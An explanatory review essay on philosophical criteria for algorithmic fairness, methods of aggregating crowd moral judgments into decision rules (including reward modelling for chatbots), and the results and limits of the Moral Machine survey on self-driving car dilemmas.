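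The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two explanations of how a predictive model can be unfair. Lazar and Stone argue that a model is unfair if it works less well for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it without unreasonably worsening its predictions for others. In their view, people who accept such a model help to perpetuate injustice, especially when past injustice caused the gap. Grant points out that someone from a poor neighbourhood who would repay a loan often has no way to prove it, because the available evidence mostly reflects the neighbourhood.

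Hedden would reply that the injustice lies outside the prediction and is often best dealt with there. A city that wants less traffic and less inequality can charge every driver for entering the centre and cut income tax for low earners, rather than trying to achieve both aims through the traffic charge. Similarly, a government could keep an accurate risk score and change the bail rules or pay reparations. Hedden concedes that such reforms may be politically impossible, and that the company writing the program usually has no power over them. In some of these cases, Hedden thinks there is good reason to alter or abandon even a fair program. The two sides may therefore recommend the same change to a program and disagree only about whether it was unfair.

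Philosophers disagree about whether a gap between groups is unfair when a third factor causes it. *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria* (Beigang, 2023) proposed comparing people who are alike in everything except, say, ethnicity. Suppose a program makes more mistakes about young people, and one ethnic group happens to be younger. Matching people by age removes the gap, and Beigang considers the program fair to that ethnic group. Loi and colleagues consider it unfair if the link between age and ethnicity is a lasting feature of the society. Matching also assumes that race or sex can be separated from everything that goes with it, which Hu and Kohler-Hausmann doubt. If being steered towards mathematics is part of what it is to be a man in some society, comparing men and women with the same degree removes part of what the comparison was supposed to measure.

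In *People are not coins*, Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) distinguish between predicting from something's own record and predicting from the records of others. Tossing a coin a thousand times shows its chance of heads, but nobody can release the same defendant a thousand times, so a program like COMPAS estimates the risk of reoffending from what other defendants did. They compare this with a car insurer that bases a careful driver's premium on the accidents of other people of the same age and sex. In their view, judging people by what others did is wrong unless something outweighs it, such as preventing a serious crime. Even then, it may be fair only if the harm of mistakes is in proportion between groups, which equalised odds might achieve.

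Viganò and colleagues claim only that this is possible. Equal error rates would not make the predictions more individual, since the careful driver would still pay for strangers' accidents. Hedden's example of defendants in rooms already covers programs trained on other people's records, yet unequal error rates between the rooms still seem harmless. Whether the groups are rooms or races seems to matter more than whether the predictions are about coins or people.

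### Error rates as evidence and as harm

Unequal error rates can be a reason to investigate a program without proving it unfair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this view to Hellman, who looks at the ratio of false positives to false negatives. A court that thinks jailing a harmless person is worse than releasing a dangerous one should hold that view equally strongly for black and white defendants. If the ratio differs between the two groups, the court may not be doing so. Hellman does not treat this difference as proof, because the ratio also depends on base rates. The coin case shows that the ratio can mislead even when base rates are equal. The program uses the same threshold in both rooms, but its false positive rate is three times its false negative rate in room A and equal to it in room B.

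Error rates also matter because of what errors do to people. A false positive gravely harms someone if it sends them to jail, but benefits them if the same score is used to assign places on a support programme. Long argues that fairness requires giving equal weight to the risk and harm of error in each group. A court should therefore set a different threshold for poor people if needlessly high bail harms them more. This argument justifies unequal thresholds without requiring equal error rates.

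Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, gives error rates a smaller role and withdraws a 2023 argument in their favour. The false positive rate describes people who are in fact harmless, but officials don't know who those people are when they decide. An airline passenger who knows he has no bomb can use that rate to work out his chance of a false alarm. The guards can only consider how often an alarm is right. Hinsch sees no general duty to act on what only the passenger knows, and concludes that a fair procedure needs equal predictive values, meaning that positive predictions are right equally often in every group, and so are negative ones. He treats gaps in error rates as a separate question of distributive justice, which is whether the resulting burdens are proportionate and fit a just society.

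The coin program fails Hinsch's test because its heads predictions are right 75 per cent of the time in one room and 60 per cent in the other, even though it ignores which room it is in. A program can also pass the test despite an obvious problem, as in an example Loi and colleagues adapt from Long. A program grades papers by 303 Buddhist and 303 Muslim students. It gives an A to 3 Buddhists and 300 Muslims and a B to everyone else. In both groups, two thirds of the As and two thirds of the Bs are correct. But only 2 of the 102 Buddhists who deserve an A get one, compared with 200 of the 201 Muslims. The program grades 404 papers correctly. A teacher who gave every Muslim an A and every Buddhist a B, without reading anything, would grade 402 correctly.

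### One principle, several criteria

Loi and colleagues try to derive the right criterion from a moral principle, which they call fair equality of chances. It requires people who are equal in whatever justifies a benefit to have equal prospects of getting it, whichever social group they belong to. U is the benefit or harm, J is the justifier, such as need or merit, and G is the person's group. For every value j and any two groups g and h:

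E(U given J = j, G = g) = E(U given J = j, G = h)

E stands for the expected value. The principle covers only socially salient groups, which are those that affect how people treat each other in many areas of life. If a court convicts more innocent people born on odd dates than on even dates, its mistakes are unjust but not unfair in this sense. If it convicts 30 per cent of innocent black men and 20 per cent of innocent white men, that is unfair, even if the difference is caused by something reliably linked to race rather than by race itself. The coin program in Hedden's example satisfies the principle because the rooms, like birth dates, do not mark socially salient groups.

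The principle produces different criteria depending on U and J. Suppose a city gives cash to children who would otherwise leave school early. The benefit is the decision, so U = D, and whether the child would leave determines whether the benefit is justified, so J = Y. With these substitutions, P(D = 1 given Y = y) must be equal in every group, which is equalised odds.

In the other example, a company lets amateurs drive racing cars. After each client has driven solo for ten hours, the company advises them whether racing is safe enough. On one view of warnings, people who were told to go ahead have a claim to survive that people who ignored a warning lack. Here the benefit is the outcome (U = Y) and the justifier is the advice (J = D). The same substitution gives equal predictive values. Baumann and Heitz (2022), in *Group Fairness in Prediction-Based Decision Making*, worked from an earlier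 version of the principle and added the last two rows of this table.

| Setting | Benefit | What justifies it | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash to keep children in school | Getting the cash | The child would otherwise leave | Equalised odds |
| Advice on racing | Surviving | Having been told to race | Equal predictive values |
| Bank loan, if only reliable borrowers have a claim | Getting the loan | Being someone who would repay | Equal opportunity |
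| Something everyone deserves equally | Getting it | Nothing sets people apart | Demographic parity |

The derivations are valid, but they depend on simple moral assumptions. Loi and colleagues admit that they chose the theory behind the racing case to fit. It leaves out injuries short of death and any pleasure in racing. In many real cases, the benefit depends on both the decision and the outcome. A loan, for example, helps someone who repays and can ruin someone who defaults. In such cases, neither equalised odds nor equal predictive values follows from the principle. The school example is also difficult to apply in practice, because if the cash works, the children who needed it stay in school and the records no longer show which children they were.

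The principle turns a dispute about statistics into one about whether need, merit or something else justifies a benefit. It doesn't settle that question, but people can debate it without knowing any statistics.

### Satisfying the metric without the norm

Goodhart's law holds that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target, so even a well-chosen fairness metric may become unreliable once a program has to satisfy it. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022) apply the law in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*, asking whether enforcing a metric distributes benefits and burdens in the way that justified using it.

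One example is a deadly disease whose preventive treatment has severe side effects. Group A has more of the disease because unjust conditions have left its members without good food. Someone who wanted to correct for that injustice might demand demographic parity, which here means treating the same share of each group. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people in group A and 100 of 1,000 in group B will fall ill, and doctors can predict exactly who. If they must treat 150 people in each group, 50 people in group A miss a treatment they need and 50 in group B suffer the side effects unnecessarily. The rule adds to the injustice it was supposed to correct. Demographic parity makes more sense for job interviews, which benefit every qualified applicant.

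Separate thresholds work well when they match the cause of the inequality. Suppose prejudiced managers take about five points off every woman's appraisal, and an employer interviews anyone with a predicted appraisal of at least 70. This single threshold treats women unequally, because a woman has to perform as well as a man appraised at 75 to get an interview. Lowering the threshold for women to 65 holds women and men to the same standard.

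The lender in the opening section had no such reason. Its usual threshold of 80 per cent reflects a loss of 400 dollars on each default. Lowering the threshold to 75 per cent for group B means acting as if a default there cost only 300 dollars. That might be justified, for instance if a refusal does more harm to people who have few other lenders. But the lender chose 75 per cent to close a gap in error rates, without considering how much a loan would help people in group B or how much a default would hurt them.

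Equalising error rates by lottery would have helped nobody in the lender's case, but it can help some people when places are limited, as with job interviews, because a place that one applicant loses goes to another. Even then, a lottery can give opposite answers to two nearly identical applicants. Hardt and colleagues' method does not limit how many people the lottery covers, so in an extreme case everyone in the group could get a random answer.

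### Stating the trade-off

In *Formalising trade-offs beyond algorithmic fairness*, Lee, Floridi and Singh (2020) propose measuring several goals side by side instead of looking for one correct fairness metric. They borrow the idea from welfare economics, which considers how well off people are and how much freedom they have as well as how equally they are treated. For example, many missed payments disappear from American credit reports after seven years. This makes predictions less accurate and treats careless and careful borrowers alike, but it gives people a fresh start, a benefit that the usual group fairness criteria do not measure.

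Lee and colleagues set out a six-step procedure. The people responsible for a program define success and work out whom mistakes would hurt. They identify the inequalities behind differences in outcomes, then the biases in their own data and methods. Next they decide what to correct. They may, for example, advertise loans in neighbourhoods the bank has neglected and leave the formula unchanged. They build several models and measure each against every goal, using what Lee and colleagues call Key Ethics Indicators. Finally, they choose a model and give their reasons.

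Their worked example compares five lending models by the total value of loans and the share of black applicants refused. A random forest did better than naive Bayes on both measures, so choosing between those two was easy. A decision tree allowed $15.6 million more in loans than logistic regression, or about 103 typical loans, but its refusal rate for black applicants was 3.8 percentage points higher. Choosing logistic regression would mean giving up about $4.1 million in lending for each percentage point reduction in that rate.

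A lender that reported only whether each model passed a fairness test would hide this trade-off. Calculating the trade-off doesn't settle whether it is worth making, and Lee and colleagues leave that to the decision-maker's values. Hinsch worries that companies free to choose among fairness measures will pick the one that suits their business, and a lender choosing between these models has the same incentive. Lee and colleagues want the lender to keep records that others can review, but the lender still decides how much a percentage point is worth.

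## How opinions are learned and combined into a decision rule, and what theory says can go wrong

A lender who doesn't want to decide alone how much a percentage point is worth could ask the public. Much of the theory about combining the answers starts from a system that Noothigattu and colleagues built for self-driving cars. The system fits a model to each voter's comparisons, averages the models and uses the average to make decisions.

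### From answers to one set of coefficients

The program describes each outcome by a list of numbers, x. In the Moral Machine survey, the list had 23 numbers, mostly counts of characters such as pregnant women, male athletes and dogs. A voter's coefficients, β, represent how much each number matters to that voter. Multiplying each number by its coefficient and adding the results gives β·x, the voter's typical utility for the outcome, which measures how much the voter favours it.

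People do not answer with perfect consistency, so the Thurstone-Mosteller model adds random noise to each utility, drawn from a bell curve with a variance of one half. The difference between two noisy utilities then has a variance of 1, and the chance that the voter picks x over z is:

P(x over z) = Φ(β·(x − z))

Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. If the voter chose x₁ over z₁ in the first question, x₂ over z₂ in the second and so on, the program looks for the β that makes all these answers most probable. It does this by maximising the log-likelihood:

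L(β) = Σ log Φ(β·(xⱼ − zⱼ))

This function is concave, so it has no local peaks lower than the highest one, and a computer can maximise it quickly even for a million voters. The Plackett-Luce model differs only in its noise, which follows the lopsided Gumbel distribution. The chance of picking x over z is then 1/(1 + e^(−β·(x − z))), which is also called the Bradley-Terry model.

Suppose there are three voters and two features, the number of people saved and the number of children among them. Option A saves three adults, so its features are (3, 0). Option B saves one adult and one child, so its features are (2, 1).

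| | Coefficients | Utility of A | Utility of B | Chance of choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | (1.0, 0.2) | 3.0 | 2.2 | 21% |
| Voter 2 | (0.6, 0.1) | 1.8 | 1.3 | 31% |
| Voter 3 | (0.2, 1.8) | 0.6 | 2.2 | 95% |
| Average model | (0.6, 0.7) | 1.8 | 1.9 | 54% |

The average model has a higher utility for B, so the car saves the adult and the child. But two of the three voters prefer A. Averaging the voters' chances of choosing B, instead of their coefficients, gives 49 per cent, so A would also win narrowly under that method. B wins only because voter 3 has a very large coefficient.

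A large coefficient may reflect consistency rather than strong feeling, because the model assumes the same amount of noise for everyone. A voter who follows a pattern without exception therefore gets larger coefficients than one who wavers. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy-preserving Crowd-guided AI Decision-making in Ethical Dilemmas*, pointed out that the method can fail when a voter is perfectly consistent. If someone saves the larger group every time, doubling the coefficients always makes the answers more probable, so the likelihood has no maximum. This will often happen when a voter answers 14 questions about 23 features, because with more coefficients than answers, some combination usually fits every answer. Wang and colleagues capped the total size of each voter's coefficients. The cap also limits how far one voter can move the average, and so how much random noise they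 need to add to keep each voter's moral views private.

### Why the voting rule stops mattering

The last step is supposed to be a vote, and different voting rules often pick different winners. Plurality picks the option that most voters rank first. The Borda rule gives an option one point for every option a voter ranks below it. Copeland's rule counts how many other options each option beats in head-to-head majority votes. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, after the averaging, the choice among these rules does not change the car's decision.

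The average model gives a probability for every possible ranking of the options, and the proof treats each probability as the share of voters in an imaginary electorate who hold that ranking. Option a swap-dominates option b if every ranking with a above b is at least as common as the same ranking with a and b swapped. In the Thurstone-Mosteller and Plackett-Luce models, a swap-dominates b whenever a's typical utility is at least as high as b's.

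The theorem covers any rule that counts all voters alike and is monotonic and neutral. Under a monotonic rule, moving a winner up in some people's rankings cannot make it lose. A neutral rule treats all options alike, so swapping two options in every ranking swaps their results. Under any rule with all three properties, the option with the highest typical utility wins, possibly tied with others.

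To see why, suppose that a swap-dominates b but the rule picks b and rejects a. Some rankings with a above b may be more common than the same rankings with a and b swapped. In each surplus copy of these rankings, we move b up until it is just below a. By monotonicity, b still wins and a still loses. We then move a down to where b used to be, and a must still lose. But this exchanges a and b in the original electorate, so by neutrality a should win, which is a contradiction.

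The car therefore only has to calculate one number for each option and pick the highest. The theorem does not show that voting rules would give the same result for real voters, because the imaginary electorate comes from a single set of coefficients, and averaging has already removed the differences between people. In the example with three voters, A wins the actual vote, but every rule the theorem covers accepts B.

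### What the 98 per cent measures

The 1,303,778 voters made 18,254,285 comparisons, or about 14 each. To test the averaging, Noothigattu and colleagues generated 3,000 dilemmas. For each, they picked voters at random, sampled a ranking from each voter's model, and applied the Borda rule to those rankings. The average model chose the same winner as the Borda rule in 98.2 per cent of dilemmas with two options and 95.1 per cent of those with ten.

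These figures measure how much accuracy the system loses by replacing 1.3 million models with one. Both sides of the comparison come from the same fitted models, so the system can score high even if those models describe the voters badly. The test also doesn't measure whether the decisions are morally right.

The researchers could check the fitting step only on simulated voters, whose true coefficients they knew. With 20 voters, ten features and five options, the fitted models produced the right winner 84.3 per cent of the time after 30 comparisons per voter, and 92.4 per cent after 100. With 20 features, the figures fell to 74.6 and 88.2 per cent. The real voters had answered far fewer questions about slightly more features. Doubling the number of simulated voters raised the 84.3 per cent figure to 89.3. Noothigattu and colleagues expected much of the noise to cancel out across the large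 number of real voters, but mistakes that most voters share would not cancel out.

### Sharing information between voters

*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) deals with the shortage of answers by assuming that members of a group resemble each other. In its hierarchical model, each person's coefficients are a random draw from a bell curve around the group's average. The program jointly estimates the average, the spread, the individual coefficients and the correlations between coefficients. If people who value infants highly also value pregnant women highly, an answer about one helps to predict an answer about the other. The model also breaks characters down into general traits, so a choice about a female doctor gives information about women and about doctors.

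In samples drawn from 10,000 Moral Machine respondents, the model used each person's first eight answers to predict the other five. Its predictions improved as the sample grew from 4 people to 128. A version that fitted each person separately did not improve, because it used no information from other people. Unlike the 98 per cent figure, these results measure predictions against real people's choices. In a separate sample of 1,727 Americans, people took longer to answer when the model gave the two choices nearly equal probabilities, which suggests that it captures something about how they decide.

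The model pulls its estimate of a person's views towards the group's average when that person has given few answers, so it is likely to do worst for people with unusual views.

### Virtual democracy and the Borda rule

A charity choosing who gets a food donation has time to consult every voter's model, unlike a car that must decide in a fraction of a second. *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that predicts how each voter would rank the options in the case at hand and counts the predictions as votes, instead of averaging the models. The choice of voting rule then matters again, and Kahng and colleagues looked for a rule whose result would rarely change because of wrong predictions.

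They assumed that prediction errors follow the Mallows model, in which the probability of a predicted ranking is proportional to φᵈ. The exponent d is the number of pairs the prediction puts in the wrong order, and φ, which is between 0 and 1, is higher when predictions are noisier. They proved that if one option's average Borda score is far enough ahead of another's, the chance that errors reverse their order shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. There is no such guarantee for rules, such as Copeland's, that follow the majority on every pair whenever those majorities form a consistent ranking.

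Suppose 100 voters rank ten options. 52 rank x first and y second, while 48 rank y first and x last, so x beats y by 52 to 48. If the program confuses neighbouring options one time in ten, it wrongly counts about five of the 52 for y. It hardly ever makes the opposite mistake about the 48, because they rank x and y far apart. It therefore predicts that y wins by about 53 to 47. Adding voters does not help, because the errors still favour y. Borda gives x 468 points and y 848, a gap too large for these errors to close.

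But y was the Borda winner from the start, although most voters prefer x. Kahng and colleagues compared each rule's result with the same rule's result without errors, so their theorem is not evidence that Borda's result is better. The example also requires an unusual electorate. *A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis* of election winners tested five rules in simulated elections with ten candidates and 100 voters.

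In that comparison, *A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of the Robustness of (Real-World) Election Winners* (2022) found that Copeland's rule and Borda were the two most robust rules when voters broadly agreed, and plurality was the least robust.

### How averaging treats a minority

Suppose 60 voters give saving passengers a coefficient of 1, and 40 voters, who would rather save pedestrians, give it −1. The average is 0.2, which is above zero, so the car always saves the passengers and never does what the 40 voters prefer.

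Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analysed what happens when two groups only partly disagree. They treated each group's coefficients as an arrow of length 1 and assumed that the options are spread evenly in all directions. The share of pairs of options on which the groups disagree is then the angle between their arrows divided by 180 degrees. The averaged arrow lies between the two, and the minority's share of the disputed pairs is the angle from the majority's arrow to the averaged one, divided by the angle between the groups' arrows. For a 60–40 split with the arrows at right angles, the averaged arrow is 33.7 degrees from the majority's, so the minority wins 33.7/90, or 37 per cent, of the disputed pairs. The same formula gives the other figures in this table.

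| Share of pairs on which the groups disagree | Disputes won by a 40% minority | Disputes won by a 30% minority |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 39% | 28% |
| Half | 37% | 26% |
| Two thirds | 34% | 21% |
| Five sixths | 26% | 13% |
| All | 0% | 0% |

Honest averaging therefore always gives the minority less than its share, but gives it nothing only when the groups are exact opposites. A majority vote on each case would be harsher because, with two united groups, the minority would lose every dispute, however mild.

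### Exaggerated answers

Voters can also gain by misreporting their views. The five visitors to the lender's website in the opening section had hardship weights of 0, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which average 6. The visitor who thinks 8 is right can raise the average to 8 by answering like someone with a weight of 18. The same answers would leave the median at 4.

In Feffer and colleagues' model, all arrows have the same length, so a group can exaggerate only by changing its arrow's direction. They proved that whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that makes the average match the majority's true preferences. If the groups reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its report, the majority gets its way wherever they disagree. For a 40 per cent minority, an equilibrium exists when the groups disagree about less than roughly 77 per cent of pairs. Above that level,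 at least one group can always gain by changing its report.

Feffer and colleagues argue that this can happen without a conspiracy, as long as individuals know the size of each group and the direction of the average. But one person among 1.3 million can barely move an average and has little reason to try. An organised campaign, or a panel of a few dozen people with a stake in the result, is a more realistic threat.

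### Arrow's theorem

Changing the voting rule cannot remove every problem. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule for combining people's rankings into a group ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a ranking whatever the voters' rankings are.
- If everyone prefers a to b, the group ranking puts a above b.
- The group's order of a and b depends only on how the voters order those two.
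- No single voter dictates the result.

Majority voting on each pair fails the first condition. If one voter ranks the options a, b, c, another ranks them b, c, a, and a third ranks them c, a, b, majorities prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a, so there is no group ranking. An example from Noothigattu and colleagues shows that Borda fails the third condition. Half the voters rank five options x, u, v, y, w, and the other half rank them y, w, x, u, v. Counting one voter from each half, x wins with 6 points to y's 5. If u and v drop out, y wins with 3 points to x's 2, although nobody has changed their mind about x and y.

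The theorem doesn't apply to averaging coefficients, because it uses more information than rankings contain. However, averaging requires assuming that a utility of 2 means the same for every voter, and the sizes of the fitted coefficients partly reflect how consistently people answered.

A related theorem by Gibbard and Satterthwaite shows that if a rule picks a single winner without using chance, and at least three options can win, it either has a dictator or sometimes rewards a voter for lying. Liu and Moitra (2021), in *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics*, showed how to limit the damage from even a large group of colluding voters, provided that everyone else is honest and has a noisy version of the same underlying ranking. The assumption of a shared ranking is hard to accept in a moral dispute. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) concludes from these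 theorems that designers should state which condition their method gives up.

### Giving a minority its share

A simple remedy is to pick a voter at random and follow that person's preferences. Nobody gains by lying, and a 40 per cent minority gets its preferred outcome 40 per cent of the time on average. But one stranger's opinion would then decide who lives or dies, and Feffer and colleagues note that even economists who studied the method found it unattractive. Taking the median of each coefficient separately also removes an individual's reason to lie, but if voters form two groups whose members all agree with each other, the result is exactly what the larger group wants.

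Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, studied rules for sharing a series of decisions proportionally among voters. One of these, Sequential Phragmén, gives every voter virtual money at the same steady rate. An option wins as soon as its supporters together have enough to pay a fixed price, which uses up all their money. If 60 voters always oppose the other 40, the 60 win three of the first five decisions and the 40 win two. Chandak and colleagues also trained a separate model on each country's Moral Machine answers and used the models' outputs as votes on new dilemmas. When the countries' preferences differed, the proportional rules satisfied them much more equally than a single model trained on everyone's answers.

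The difficulty is that each decision depends on earlier ones, so two identical accidents could end differently because the majority had won the previous vote. Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, avoided this by looking for one fixed set of coefficients that treats groups proportionally over time. Instead of the ordinary average, which minimises the squared distances to the voters' arrows, they used an angular mean, which minimises the squared angles. With a 60–40 split, it lies 40 per cent of the way from the majority's arrow to the minority's, so the minority wins 40 per cent of disputes. They proved that, with any number of groups, the share of pairs on which each group agrees with the resulting order is at least as large as the group's share of voters. The proof assumes, as Feffer and colleagues did, that options are spread evenly in all directions,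 and the guarantee holds only on average over many decisions.

The compromise can be strange when two groups want nearly opposite things. Suppose 60 voters care only about saving the young, with coefficients of (1, 0) for age and legality. The other 40 want to save the old and care slightly about whether people were crossing legally, with coefficients of (−0.98, 0.17). The angular mean is (0.37, 0.93), so the car would decide mainly by who was crossing legally, even though the first group ignores this and the second gives it little weight.

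Baharav and colleagues compared five methods on three real datasets, including the Moral Machine. Averaging can shut out a minority, but the voters in each dataset were similar enough that every method, including the ordinary average, gave all of them their proportional share. The angular mean did clearly better only after the researchers selected voters and cases to create more disagreement.

### The same problem in training chatbots

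Companies that build chatbots also combine people's judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a program uses everyone's comparisons to fit a single reward model, a formula that scores answers. The company then trains the chatbot to give answers that score highly. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys research that treats this process as a form of voting.

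The usual reward model is Bradley-Terry, and according to *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), its best fit ranks answers in the same order as the Borda rule. An answer that 52 people in 100 like best and 48 like least can therefore lose to one that everybody ranks near the top. Adding near-copies of an answer can also change the result. In the example with five options, u and v come right after x in both rankings, as slightly reworded versions of x might, and including them makes x win. The same paper cites a 2025 result that weighting comparisons differently in the fit can make it robust to such near-copies.

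Requiring the score to be a weighted sum of features creates further problems because it makes some rankings impossible. Ge and colleagues proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) that the usual method of fitting the score can then rank option b above option a even though every voter prefers a. It can also contradict the majority on some pairs even when the majorities are consistent with each other. Averaging separate models for each voter, as Noothigattu and colleagues did, at least avoids the first fault, because if every voter's model scores a above b, the average does too.

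Ge and colleagues proposed building the ranking from the top. For each place, their method considers the options that some weighted sum could put there and picks the one with the most head-to-head wins, never placing an option above one that everybody prefers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that this removes both faults and that a computer can do it by solving a series of linear programs. But under this method, two groups of voters that each produce the same ranking can produce a different one when combined. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers an algorithm that also works when people have compared only some of the options or when majorities form a cycle. It still sometimes breaks the two conditions, though less often than Bradley-Terry does.

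## The Moral Machine, a worldwide web survey on self-driving cars

Noothigattu and colleagues got their 18 million comparisons from the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened in June 2016. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) used a larger set of 39.61 million decisions to learn how people think a self-driving car should act when it cannot avoid killing someone. The set covers decisions made by 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories up to December 2017.

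### Thirteen accidents

Visitors see pictures of two possible outcomes of an accident. A self-driving car's brakes have failed, and it must either stay on course or swerve. Each choice kills one group of characters and spares the other, and visitors click on the outcome they prefer. Each group has one to five members, drawn from 20 characters that include boys, pregnant women, elderly men, athletes, executives, doctors, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat.

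A session has 13 of these dilemmas. Two dilemmas cover each of six contrasts: young against old, women against men, fit against unfit, high against low social status, humans against pets, and more characters against fewer. In the first five contrasts, the two groups are the same size. In the last, the larger group consists of the smaller group's characters plus one to four more. The thirteenth dilemma combines characters at random.

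The program also randomises three features of the accident: which group dies if the car stays on course, whether one group is inside the car or both are on the road, and whether pedestrians are crossing with the signal, against it, or where there is no signal. This gives about 26 million possible dilemmas, not counting the fully random ones.

### The average marginal component effect

If a visitor saves a girl who is crossing legally and lets the car kill an elderly woman who is crossing against the signal, we can't tell from that one answer whether the visitor cares about age, the law or both. Randomisation separates the two, because over many dilemmas young people cross legally as often as elderly people do. Awad and colleagues could therefore calculate the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which is how much an attribute such as youth raises a group's chance of survival, averaged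 over everything else that varies. This table shows the calculation with invented numbers for two groups of pedestrians.

| Situation | Young group spared | Elderly group spared |
|---|---|---|
| No signal | 80% | 20% |
| Young cross legally, elderly illegally | 90% | 10% |
| Young cross illegally, elderly legally | 55% | 45% |
| Average | 75% | 25% |

The AMCE is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. This average counts the three situations equally. On the real website, dilemmas without signals were more common, so the researchers gave extra weight to the others.

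*ConjointNet* (2025), which uses the same data to test a new way of predicting choices, notes that this kind of analysis requires full randomisation, which the Moral Machine lacked. For example, its scenarios could not show passengers crossing a road illegally. Awad and colleagues dealt with this by comparing passengers with pedestrians only where there was no signal, and legal with illegal crossing only where both groups were on foot.

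### What visitors chose

*The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) lists all nine effects. One of the two groups always survives, so an effect of 0.49 means visitors spared the favoured group in about 74.5 per cent of the dilemmas and the other group in 25.5 per cent. The last column converts each effect in the same way.

| Preference for sparing | AMCE | Favoured group spared |
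|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 | 79% |
| More characters over fewer | 0.51 | 75.5% |
| The young over the elderly | 0.49 | 74.5% |
| People crossing legally over illegally | 0.35 | 67.5% |
| Higher over lower social status | 0.35 | 67.5% |
| The fit over the unfit | 0.16 | 58% |
| Women over men | 0.12 | 56% |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 | 55% |
| Whoever survives if the car stays on course | 0.06 | 53% |

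In about a quarter of the number dilemmas, visitors let the larger group die, although it contained the same characters as the smaller group plus others. Some of the extra characters were pets or criminals, and some visitors may have been following the crossing signals or refusing to make the car swerve.

Awad and colleagues also compared single characters with an ordinary adult. A girl's chance of survival was 15 percentage points higher than the adult's, and a cat's was 16 points lower. Babies had the highest chance of survival, and criminals had a lower chance than dogs. Almost half a million visitors reported their age, sex, education, income, politics and religion. None of these traits reversed a preference. For instance, men also favoured women, though less strongly than women did.

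In 2017 a German government commission drew up ethical rules for self-driving cars. The commission agreed with the Moral Machine's visitors that human life comes before animal life, and it left open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many. But it prohibited any distinction by personal features such as age, which conflicts with the preference for sparing younger people, one of the three strongest in the survey.

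The size of each AMCE, and so the order of the nine preferences, depends partly on which groups the website put against each other, so the AMCE is not a fixed measure of how much people care about something. The age dilemmas had a younger group and an older one. If half of them had instead had two groups of similar age, visitors could not have used age to decide those, and the AMCE for age would have been about half as large. Awad and colleagues expected the same halving for sex, fitness, status and species, and an increase for legality. Legal crossing, at 0.35 or more, would then have ranked above both youth (about 0.25) and being human (0.29). The researchers later added a few such dilemmas but left them out of the main results, partly because they thought including them would make the comparison between attributes unfair.

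### Differences between countries

Awad and colleagues calculated the nine effects separately for the 130 countries with at least 100 participants. They put the effects on a common scale, and a program then repeatedly merged the most similar countries or groups of countries until three large clusters remained.

The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and its participants had weaker preferences for sparing the young and people of high status. The Southern cluster contains Latin America, France and some territories with a history of French rule. Its participants had stronger preferences for sparing the young, people of high status, women and the fit, and a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets. The preferences for sparing pedestrians and people crossing legally were about equally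 strong in all three clusters.

To check whether the clusters were meaningful, the researchers also had the program form nine groups and compared them with the nine regions of the Inglehart–Welzel map, which classifies countries by culture. With the best pairing of groups and regions, about 54 per cent of the countries matched, far more than when the researchers grouped countries at random. Some of the groupings were odd, with Singapore and Sri Lanka placed with Germany and Norway, and Brazil with Russia and Poland.

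These are mostly differences in degree, which a rescaled chart can exaggerate. For each kind of preference, the project's website gives the country with the weakest preference a 0 and the country with the strongest a 1. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) warns against reading a 0 as indifference. Japan scores 0 for saving more characters, but its AMCE is 0.374, so Japanese participants still saved the larger group about 69 per cent of the time.

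The preferences correlated with several national traits. Participants in individualistic countries more strongly preferred to save larger groups and young people. Those in richer countries with a stronger rule of law were less inclined to spare people who crossed illegally. The preference for saving people of high status was stronger where incomes were more unequal, and the preference for saving women was stronger where women's health and survival prospects were better relative to men's. The rank correlations ranged from 0.29 to 0.50, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means two rankings agree perfectly.

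Awad and colleagues took these patterns as a sign that the data were reliable, and careless clicking would be unlikely to produce them. But the patterns don't show that the participants were representative of their countries' populations. If the visitors from every country were mostly young men, the differences between countries could still look as expected while each country's estimates were wrong for its whole population.

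### Who answered, and what reweighting can repair

The participants chose to visit the site and were not representative of any country's population. Women made up 27 per cent of the roughly 586,000 who gave usable personal details. Most participants were in their 20s or 30s and had been to college.

Reweighting can correct for such imbalances. Suppose the AMCE for sparing women is 0.20 among women and 0.09 among men. In a sample that is 27 per cent women, the average is 0.12. If the researchers weight the answers so that women count for half the total, the average rises to about 0.15.

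Awad and colleagues did this for the United States, using census data on age, sex, income and education. They divided the population into 300 combinations of these traits and weighted each one to match the census. Nobody in the survey fitted 20 of the combinations, which cover less than 4 per cent of the population. Only the weak preference for pedestrians changed much, and the five strongest preferences stayed in the same order.

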